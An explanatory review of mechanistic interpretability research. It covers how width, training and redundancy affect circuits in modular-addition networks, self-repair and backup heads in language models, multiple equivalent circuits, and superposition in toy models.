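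Early in training, the neurons do not influence one another. Chance determines which frequency comes to dominate each neuron, and a wide layer covers every frequency with many phases simply because it has many neurons. He et al. note that a network can learn the task without being wide, but that a large width makes its mechanism much easier to interpret. In this case, excess capacity produces the clean statistical pattern that lets a researcher describe 512 neurons with one formula.

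Weight decay matters when the network sees only some of the possible sums. Networks trained this way often grok, meaning they fit the training examples early but only much later, and quite suddenly, start to answer new ones correctly. When He and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the 529 input pairs with strong weight decay, they found three stages of training.

At first the network memorised its training pairs. It could also answer a new pair such as (8, 3) if it had trained on (3, 8), which brought test accuracy to around 70%, but it failed on pairs that were new in both orders. Each neuron already had a leading frequency, mixed with noise at other frequencies. In the second stage, the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the rest, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was so low that weight decay caused nearly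 all the remaining change in the network, slowly bringing test accuracy to 100%.

A researcher who examined the network after the first stage would have found the right algorithm partly obscured by noise. Further training made the algorithm readable without removing any neurons.

### How many frequencies a network learns

The number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its size. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compared networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on moduli from 59 to 66. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, where each number has its own input, learned about n/2 frequencies for a modulus n, which is all of them. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding, which represents each input as a learned list of numbers, sharply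 reduced the number of frequencies. Earlier studies of small transformers, which have such embeddings, had found only three to eight.

A handful of frequencies is enough because each one narrows down the answer. McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you find a number modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. Suppose these are 3 and 10. The numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors like this. But each frequency still gives high scores to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, as 3, 12 and 21 did at frequency 5, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder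 Theorem.

They also estimate how many randomly chosen frequencies, m, a network needs:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where ρ is the desired probability of success and δm is the desired margin. If ρ is ½ and δ is about 0.16, this simplifies to m > ln n, which is 3.1 for a modulus of 23 and 4.5 for 91. The derivation relies on approximations, so these are guides, not exact thresholds. In experiments with moduli up to several thousand, though, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of n.

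Seven of the 11 frequencies in the 512-neuron network are probably surplus if the aim is just to get the right answer. But the network needs them to reach the lowest possible loss, since the margin is largest when it uses all 11.

McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why depth or an embedding causes the drop. One possible reason is that a shared embedding makes frequencies compete for the same space across the whole network. With one-hot inputs, they compete separately inside each neuron, so every frequency can win somewhere. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied network-wide competition in networks with trainable embeddings and a modulus of 59. All 29 possible circles were faintly present at the start, but only three to five survived training. Those with stronger initial signals were more likely to survive.

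Only two experiments directly test how width affects the number of frequencies, and they found opposite effects. Ding and colleagues varied the size of the embedding from 16 to 128 numbers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and more circles survived in larger embeddings. They suggest that these redundant circles may make networks more robust but harder to interpret, though they did not measure interpretability. McCracken and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 128 to 8,196 neurons and concluded that more overparameterized networks learn fewer frequencies. They add that training settings also affect the number, in ways they don't fully understand. The two results are compatible because one experiment widened the embedding that contains the circles and the other widened the layer that computes with them. Still, neither supports a general rule that extra width increases the number of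 frequencies.

There is better evidence that width makes single neurons cleaner. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks for each combination of three architectures and several widths, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons. In the narrower networks, many neurons had a weaker second frequency alongside their main one. As width increased, this second frequency faded and a single wave described the neurons better.

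### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks can place numbers on identical circles and still add them differently. Zhong and colleagues distinguish two methods. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of a and b to obtain the sum of their angles, so each circle contributes the ideal score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The Pizza takes the point halfway between a and b and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. Its score is

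|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The additional factor is the halfway point's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, the halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8. The sums are 8 and 10, but the halfway point is the same, so it can't be used to distinguish them on this circle.

Several circles can compensate for each other's blind spots, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a Pizza network with a modulus of 59, accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding and 91.4% when they kept three. A Clock network with three circles reached 100%. The Pizza network's embedding also contained three further circles with a different spacing. These had little influence on its answers, but a researcher who looked only at the embedding would probably count six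 working copies. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles compensated for the blind spots early in training and later stopped doing so.

Width can affect which algorithm a network learns, as well as how many copies of it run. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with widths from 32 to 512 and varied how much the networks relied on attention, which makes the Clock's multiplication easy. Strong attention led to the Clock and weak attention to the Pizza, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Some networks fell between the two, possibly because some of their circles worked as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

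McCracken and colleagues argue that both algorithms carry out the same approximate Chinese Remainder procedure and differ only in detail. They also offer an explanation for why circular embeddings don't always appear. By a strict test, only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had them, and other runs produced lines or looping curves. McCracken and colleagues traced such shapes to plots that paired a direction from one frequency with a direction from another, which mixed two circles that were both present in the embeddings.

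### Who does the work in a wide layer

Counting frequencies does not tell us how many neurons carry them. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured this in networks that add modulo 31. If aⱼ is the size of neuron j's output weights, the effective number of neurons is

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

The effective number of neurons equals the layer's width if all neurons have equally large output weights, and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero output weights. With ordinary training, a layer of 256 neurons had an effective number of 154, and about 84 of the neurons were nearly unused.

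They then changed only the training procedure, rescaling the gradient of each neuron's input weights to the same length at every step without changing its direction. The effective number rose to 254 out of 256. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, and several checks showed that the network still used the same circular algorithm, in its Clock form.

Neurons with small gradients eventually fall out of use because little counteracts weight decay, which steadily shrinks their weights. Weight decay had this effect because Sager and colleagues added it to the gradient before the optimizer, Adam, rescaled both. With AdamW, a common variant that applies the decay separately, the effective share was already 93% without any intervention. The study by He and colleagues used AdamW, which may be why all 512 of its neurons ended up with weights of similar size.

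Sager and colleagues also varied the width of the hidden layers:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Effective number, ordinary training | Effective number, equalised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 31 |
| 128 | 101 | 127 |
| 512 | 205 | 509 |
| 2,048 | 332 | 2,046 |

Under ordinary training, a wider layer uses more neurons but a smaller share of them. Even the effective number of neurons overstates how many the layer needs. When Sager and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important neuron, about 70 remaining neurons were enough for 95% test accuracy in a layer of 256, and 73 in a layer of 2,048. Equalising the gradients during training raised these figures to 155 and 171, while giving each neuron a trainable scaling factor cut them to 24 and 18. Networks trained with only 32 neurons per hidden layer reached at least 96% accuracy. The size of an extracted circuit therefore reflects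 how the network was trained at least as much as how difficult the task is.

Spreading the work over more neurons did not make each one harder to interpret. On average, a neuron's main frequency accounted for 88% of the strength of its input weights under equalised gradients, compared with 67% under ordinary training. Some of that difference may come from the nearly unused neurons, whose weights are less likely to settle on a clean frequency. Ablation did become less informative, because Sager and colleagues had to delete 61 of the neurons whose removal did the most damage, instead of 23, to push test accuracy below 50%.

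### From one group to the whole network

A researcher who understands one frequency group understands most of the others too. McCracken and colleagues show this by relabelling each input t as kt mod p, which turns a wave of frequency k into a wave of frequency 1. After relabelling, neurons from different groups are nearly identical, so the extra groups add very little to the length of the explanation.

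However, studying one group in isolation is misleading. Ding and colleagues found that their networks could not do the task with one circle, still had a considerable loss with two, and came close to zero loss with three, so a single group looks like an algorithm that doesn't work. Ablating one group is just as misleading. In the idealised case with p = 23, removing one whole frequency lowers the margin from 11.5 to 9.5 and changes no answers, so the group appears to do nothing, although it contributes to every sum. Seeing why the network has several groups requires adding up their scores.

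Some groups may also not follow the pattern. There may be mixtures of Clock and Pizza, and in about a quarter of their runs with a modulus of 91, McCracken and colleagues found neurons that combine several related frequencies. In one network, deleting an entire group of four such neurons barely affected accuracy. And researchers could sort the neurons only because a standard tool, the Fourier transform, splits any wave into its frequencies.

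Even the full set of groups does not account for everything the network computes. Sager and colleagues fitted the circular formula to their networks' scores. The formula alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair, but in 256-neuron layers it explained only 54% of the variation in the scores under ordinary training and 47% under equalised gradients. The unexplained part varied considerably between training runs, so it is probably not a second algorithm that all the networks share. Networks with 2,048-neuron layers were closer to the textbook algorithm, with the formula explaining 66% of the variation under ordinary training and 90% under equalised gradients.

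## Backup components and rival circuits

Removing one frequency group from a modular-addition network changes no answers, because the other groups work as before and still keep the correct answer ahead by a wide margin. When researchers ablate one component of a language model, later components often change their output and compensate for part of the missing effect. This self-repair makes the ablated component look less important than it was. A network may also contain several circuits that can each reproduce a behaviour, and a researcher who finds one has no obvious reason to look for the others.

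### Measuring self-repair

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. It computes the logits from the final residual stream. Since the stream is a sum, researchers can work out how much each component adds to the correct token's logit. This is the component's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing it with the result of an ablation:

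1. Run the model normally and record the direct effect of one attention head. Suppose it is 0.5.
2. Run the model on the same text again, but replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. The head's direct effect drops to about 0, a change of −0.5. All later components respond freely.
3. Compare the correct token's logit in the two runs. The difference is the total effect of the ablation. Suppose it is −0.2.
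4. Subtract the change in direct effect from the total effect: −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The model has recovered 0.3 of the lost 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would credit the head with 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it contributed.

The method suits heads that write the answer directly. A head in an early layer may matter only because later heads use its output. Its direct effect is then close to zero, so the subtraction is a poor measure of its importance.

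### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues first found self-repair by accident in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They were studying indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. In this task, the model completes a sentence that introduces two people and then has one give something to the other. For example, "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". The researchers traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Three of these, the name movers, perform the last step by attending to the name that appears only once and copying it to the output. On average, the model's logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the wrong one.

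When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, this difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over the copying. In the intact model, four of these backup name movers behaved much like the name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong name. From the ablation alone, the three heads that normally write the answer would seem to matter little.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the backups. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step, so training favors networks with backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that self-repair can occur without it. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained without dropout, on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, when they ablated attention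 layer 18, layer 20 contributed more than usual. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of what the ablation removed.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers or special tasks. They found self-repair in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. It was usually incomplete, and it varied widely between tokens. The rest of the model could make up for most of an ablated head's contribution on one token and little of it on the next. Sometimes it overcompensated, so that ablating a useful head raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits. A few components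 matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair hides part of their effect. Components near the threshold for inclusion in a circuit are more likely to be misclassified.

### Spare parts and counterweights

Some self-repair involves no spare component, so self-repair alone doesn't show that a model has surplus parts. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the rescaling amplifies the rest by 2%. The new logit is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets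 around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

They also found neurons in late MLP blocks that partly cancel what earlier heads have written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula therefore gives 0.7 of self-repair, although the neuron was already counteracting the head before the ablation.

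Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this release explains self-repair in general. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the judgement. Instead of only deleting the signal in these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues set it to several strengths λ, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value it would have for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured the contribution E of units further downstream and fitted a straight line:

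E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength and sign of its response to them. A unit with an own contribution of 0.1 and a γ of −0.5 contributes −0.4 in the intact model and 0.1 when the core neurons' signal is neutral. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, even though the rise of 0.5 looks like repair. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. A dormant backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal was weak enough, and then the backup would switch on.

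Of the 81 downstream units tested, 68 responded reliably to the core neurons, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the units' contributions at three strengths predicted their contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

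This is good evidence that many compensating units are already active before any ablation, but weaker evidence that all self-repair has a single explanation. Three of the ten name-circuit heads did not fit, and Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 units for having output weights linked to words about truth and falsehood, a criterion that may favour some kinds of unit over others.

Other proposed causes do involve surplus ability. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training steps may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that still work despite the damage. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that many layers can each improve on the current guess, so a later head performs a task if no earlier head has. In support, they report that the backup name movers start copying names when they receive the residual stream that normally reaches the name movers. But they note that some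 basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have backups.

### Self-repair in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found that self-repair decreased with model size on a task that small models already do well. If excess capacity supplied the backups, self-repair should have increased. The study gave the name task to six Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. All six preferred the right name on at least 99% of the prompts, so the larger ones had far more capacity than this task needs.

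Models of different sizes must be damaged equally to be compared, so in each model Gupta and colleagues ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the name to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They then measured how far the logit difference between the two names fell.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
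| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models overcompensated, so their preference for the right name grew slightly. The largest recovered only a third of what it lost. OPT, another family of models, showed the same overall trend.

Gupta and colleagues split the repair into its sources with an exact identity:

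H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the logit difference, and D is the direct contribution removed. R comes from copy-suppression heads, which attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. B is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is the effect of rescaling.

Most of the trend comes from R and B. In the smallest model, the copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, so ablation could remove a lot of suppression. In the 12B model, they subtracted only 0.2. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot in their middle layers and rely on suppression to correct it. Consistent with this, the logit difference peaks partway through the network and then falls in the four smaller models, while in the two largest it is highest at the end. Gupta and colleagues haven't shown that the overshoot causes the suppression.

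The response of other attention heads also shrank. In the 410M model, it offset about 80% of the loss that remained after copy suppression had eased, but in the 12B model it offset only 9%. The 12B model still had backups, though. When Gupta and colleagues held its most responsive heads at their normal output, it lost another 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all its heads was only 0.07. This may be because heads responding in opposite directions largely cancel out. In the 1B model, one head accounted for 90% of the helpful response, while in the 12B model it took 34 heads to account for the same share.

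So in this task, larger models repair less, but their repair is spread over more heads and is harder to trace. Comparing models at equal damage also misses another form of redundancy. The number of heads that retrieve names rose from 98 in the 410M model to 389 in the 12B model, so a single head could still look dispensable in a large model because many others do the same thing. This evidence all comes from sentences built on a few templates and may not carry over to other behaviours.

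### What joint ablations measure

If ablating one part at a time is misleading, researchers can ablate several together and compare the result with the sum of the single effects:

ratio = joint effect / sum of single effects

The ratio depends on how the parts are arranged. Suppose that two parts are responsible for a behaviour of size 1:

| Arrangement | Loss from ablating each part alone | Loss from ablating both | Ratio |
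|---|---|---|---|
| Equal copies whose outputs add up | ½ and ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps in a chain | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A part and a perfect backup | 0 and 0 | 1 | no upper limit |

Ablating a component and its backups together does more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating the three name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

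*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activity with a few features from a long list, then ablated 4,065 features in layer 5 one at a time and found about 1.39 million links to features in three later layers. Kendiukhov's earlier study had found only 52,116 links because it traced just 30 features, chosen for their known biological meaning. In the full map, 8 of the 20 most connected features had no known meaning, so choosing features that are easy to label would have missed them.

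The joint ablations were much less exhaustive, covering 20 pairs in the earlier study and 8 triples in the new one. Most combinations were of features related to the same biological process, such as cell division. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Ablating a third feature after the first two usually added very little. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, only 7 were larger than the sum of the single effects.

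Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that increases with the number of features involved. The features do seem to overlap, but features that act in sequence also produce a ratio below 1. Each triple combined features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so some may have been successive stages of one computation rather than spare copies.

The unit of measurement may also explain part of the result. Kendiukhov measured each effect with Cohen's d, which divides an average change by a measure of spread. If that is the spread of the changes from cell to cell, even unrelated features give ratios below 1. Two equal and independent changes double the average but multiply the spread by √2, so the ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71. With three changes, it is 1/√3, or 0.58. Because these values are close to 0.74 and 0.59, the ratios alone are weak evidence of spare capacity. The small contribution of the third feature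 is better evidence that some of the overlap is real.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Self-repair distorts measurements of how important a single part is, and redundancy can also mislead a researcher studying a whole circuit. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right output if either works. Each circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly by itself, so a researcher could find one, confirm that it works, and miss the other.

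Méloux and colleagues found that their tiny logic-gate networks had more possible explanations as they got wider. Even a single network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained on XOR, contained 85 different circuits that computed the function without error. On average, the neurons of each circuit could stand for logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, which makes roughly 45,500 explanations in total.

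One neuron can fit several descriptions. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its activation equals the number that are true. If the researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR. With a cutoff of 1.5, it computes AND. XOR can also be computed in more than one way, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a".

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. To check a match, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They tried only two XOR algorithms on the same network but found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Across many networks, the median number of matches rose from 8 at width 2 to 3,700 at width 5. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

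Changes to training did not solve the problem. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of valid circuits but increased the total number of interpretations, and it did not significantly affect the search that started from algorithms. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits for their part of the computation.

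A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, varied the architecture and training of similar small networks. Wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Having a unique circuit was only weakly linked to L1 penalties and to orthogonalization, which pushes sets of weights to point in unrelated directions. Task complexity mattered a great deal. On simpler tasks, the networks converged on one causal pathway but contained a growing number of redundant circuits.

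A simpler task leaves more spare capacity in the same network, so this fits the earlier finding that networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations. But the phrase "one causal pathway" suggests that a high circuit count can overstate how many mechanisms a network has.

### Different circuits, same algorithm

Two circuits can use different neurons to run the same algorithm. In modular addition, many subsets of the frequency groups give the right answer, and all of them add angles on circles, so listing each subset as a rival explanation would be misleading. The same is true of some of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted, but not all of them, because some of their explanations attribute different steps to the same neurons.

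The reply also requires a way to tell whether two circuits share an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test this without describing the algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this for two networks, they alter parts of each network outside its known circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether each network's internal activity is closer to that of its own altered version or to that of the other network, allowing for any linear transformation between them. The score is near 1 if the two comparisons are indistinguishable and near 0 if a network always resembles its own altered version more.

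Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known answers. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Transformers with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test also detected partial similarity.

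They then applied it to the name task. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies of the circuits, which found that Pythia models of different sizes share one algorithm and that GPT-2 models use another. Sun and Toneva also cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that the circuits in larger models need more components even when the algorithm stays the same. In this case, extra size makes the explanation longer but doesn't change the algorithm, so a researcher could learn it from a smaller model.

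The match may be only approximate. Gupta and colleagues found that small Pythia models rely much more on copy suppression than large ones, which changes how they respond to ablation. The test also starts from a given circuit, so it can't show which of several rival circuits is the right one.

### Looking for what a circuit leaves out

Most circuit studies check whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. Wang and colleagues call this faithfulness, and their 26-head circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit without backup heads came closer to the full model. Faithfulness shows that a circuit is sufficient but does not measure what the circuit omits.

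They therefore added a completeness test. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the whole model, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set of parts K within the circuit. In the example with two parallel circuits, suppose the researcher has found only one. If K is that whole circuit, nothing remains of C, but M still works because of the other copy. The large gap exposes the omission.

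The GPT-2 circuit's completeness is hard to test because its 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets. The circuit looked complete when tested on random subsets, but a search for failures found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Wang and colleagues also required each head to matter after some other parts of the circuit were removed, which is a fair test for redundant heads, and all 26 passed.

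Another way to test necessity is to remove a circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this check on circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. The second search found almost nothing in any of the four models tested. Compact backups are therefore not universal, although the search could have missed a backup that was spread over many connections or required a different measure to detect.

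Searching for backups by joint ablation takes many more evaluations as the number of heads ablated together grows. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from primary components that the researcher has already found. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the primary components in place and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. With the three name movers as the primary components, this takes 284 evaluations.

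The comparison is necessary because a perfectly dormant backup does nothing in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup's activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone can all be identical to those of an irrelevant part. Their method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. This depended on removing the right three heads. When they removed other sets of three that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. Adding the heads the method found to an incomplete circuit cut its completeness gap from 0.47 to 0.24. Circuits in eight other models also improved more with heads chosen this way than with random ones.

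This still requires a good starting set, and a search for growing effects would tend to miss an opposing component that compensates by opposing less. Finding both kinds of compensation requires recording which effects shrink as well as which grow.

When several circuits pass every test, picking the smallest would be arbitrary. A researcher can instead report them as a family, separating the parts that occur in every circuit from those that can replace one another. For the 85 XOR circuits, that would show whether they implement different algorithms or the same one in different neurons. Even a developer who doesn't mind which explanation is right and only wants to switch a behaviour off has to disable any backups along with the circuit.

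## What happens when a network has too little room

A network with too few neurons can be hard to interpret because each neuron may do several unrelated jobs. According to the superposition hypothesis, the best-known explanation, a network with more useful features than neurons gives each feature its own direction across many neurons and lets the directions overlap a little. When one feature is active, this overlap makes several others appear weakly active too, which researchers call interference. Features that are rarely active are seldom active at the same time, so the network can gain more from storing extra features than it loses to interference.

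Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They used synthetic data with features they had chosen, so they could check which ones a network stored and how, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features in web text.

### Two features, one neuron

The smallest example is a network that has to copy two numbers, x₁ and x₂, to its output through a single neuron. Each number is a feature that is active with probability p, independently of the other. An active feature takes a value chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and an inactive one is 0. The two outputs each have a ReLU, but the neuron doesn't, so its activation can be negative.

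The network could keep x₁ and drop x₂. Its best output for x₂ is then always the mean, p/2, and the expected squared error is the variance of x₂, p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, it could store both features with opposite signs:

h = x₁ − x₂, with outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h)

If only x₁ is active, with a value of 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. Errors occur only when both features are active. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random values averages 1/6, so the total squared error across the two outputs averages 1/3 when both features are active. Both are active with probability p², so the expected squared error is p²/3.

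| Probability that a feature is active | Error when sharing | Error when keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.098 |

Sharing gives a lower error when p is below 4/7. For features that are active 1% of the time, it cuts the error about a hundredfold. If errors on x₂ count I times as much as errors on x₁, with I no greater than 1, the threshold becomes 4I/(2 + 5I). A feature a tenth as important as the other is therefore worth storing only if both are active less than 16% of the time.

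A researcher who records this neuron will see it respond to both features. When both are equally strong, its activation is 0, the same as when neither is present. With a second neuron, the network can represent each feature separately and avoid this error, so sharing a neuron no longer has any benefit.

The calculation compares only two strategies, and training might find others. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks on the same problem, varying how rare the features were and how much the second one mattered. As in the calculation, small changes in these settings could abruptly switch the result between ignoring the second feature, sharing the dimension between both features, and giving the second feature the whole dimension.

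### Where extra dimensions go

The larger toy networks compress many features into fewer dimensions and then try to recover them:

h = Wx, with outputs ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants that training also adjusts. A negative constant helps because it pushes small amounts of interference below zero, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Without the final ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never helps.

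One of these networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented only the five most important. As features became rarer, it represented more of them by having some share dimensions, starting with the less important ones. At first, the features that shared a dimension formed opposite pairs, as in the two-feature example. When features were rarer still, they formed tighter arrangements, such as five features at the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions.

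Elhage and colleagues also found that when features far outnumbered dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features a toy network learned, so each feature still had the same fraction of a dimension. Such a network could grow tenfold without its features overlapping any less, because the added dimensions would go to features it had not learned before. The overlap would end only when the network had room for every feature worth learning, which is close to what excess capacity means here.

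That prediction is useful for thinking about large models, but it assumes that features are independent and equally rare. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings extend to real networks.

### Memorised examples instead of features

A network without room for all the features in its data may still have room to memorise its training examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained much the same toy network on limited amounts of data. Each example had about 10 active features out of a possible 10,000, and the network had to compress it into two dimensions.

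When Henighan and colleagues trained the network on few examples and plotted its features, they looked like a random scatter. A plot of where the network placed each example showed a regular polygon with one example at each corner, because the network was treating each example as a feature. With many thousands of examples, it stored five real features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate training set sizes, neither plot showed a clear pattern, and the network was harder to interpret.

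The error on new examples also rose in this middle range before falling again. This is a form of double descent, which can occur as either the dataset or the network grows. Henighan and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions, and in some regions a larger network did worse on new data. They didn't measure interpretability across those sizes. Still, if the disorder follows the error, widening a network could make it either easier or harder to interpret, depending on how much data it is trained on.

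Two outside researchers replicated the main findings. One of them, Adam Jermyn, found that networks began to learn real features once the dataset contained each feature about 10 times, and that changing the weight decay didn't change this threshold. The messy range ran from roughly 700 to 5,000 examples in the original experiment but from 100 to 20,000 in Jermyn's, and nobody could explain the difference.

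Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network represented it at one of the five corners of the pentagon, displacing a real feature. Language models are trained on some passages many times, so they may well hold a mixture of memorised examples and general features too.

### Sharing by accident

Scarcity is one cause of polysemantic neurons, but Lecomte et al. show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that features can also end up sharing a neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. An earlier write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with a toy network that has n features, at least as many neurons, and an L1 penalty on activations.

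The penalty makes each feature settle in one neuron, usually the one to which the random starting weights happened to tie it most strongly. With m neurons, any two features start out tied to the same one with probability 1/m. Half the time their weights have the same sign, and the features interfere until at least one is driven out. Otherwise the signs are opposite, the output ReLU keeps the features apart, and both stay. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is roughly

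n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. This means about half the features share a neuron in the narrower layer, compared with about 3% in the wider one. Experiments across that range matched the formula well. Eliminating accidental sharing would take roughly as many neurons as the number of features squared, which is unrealistic for a large model.

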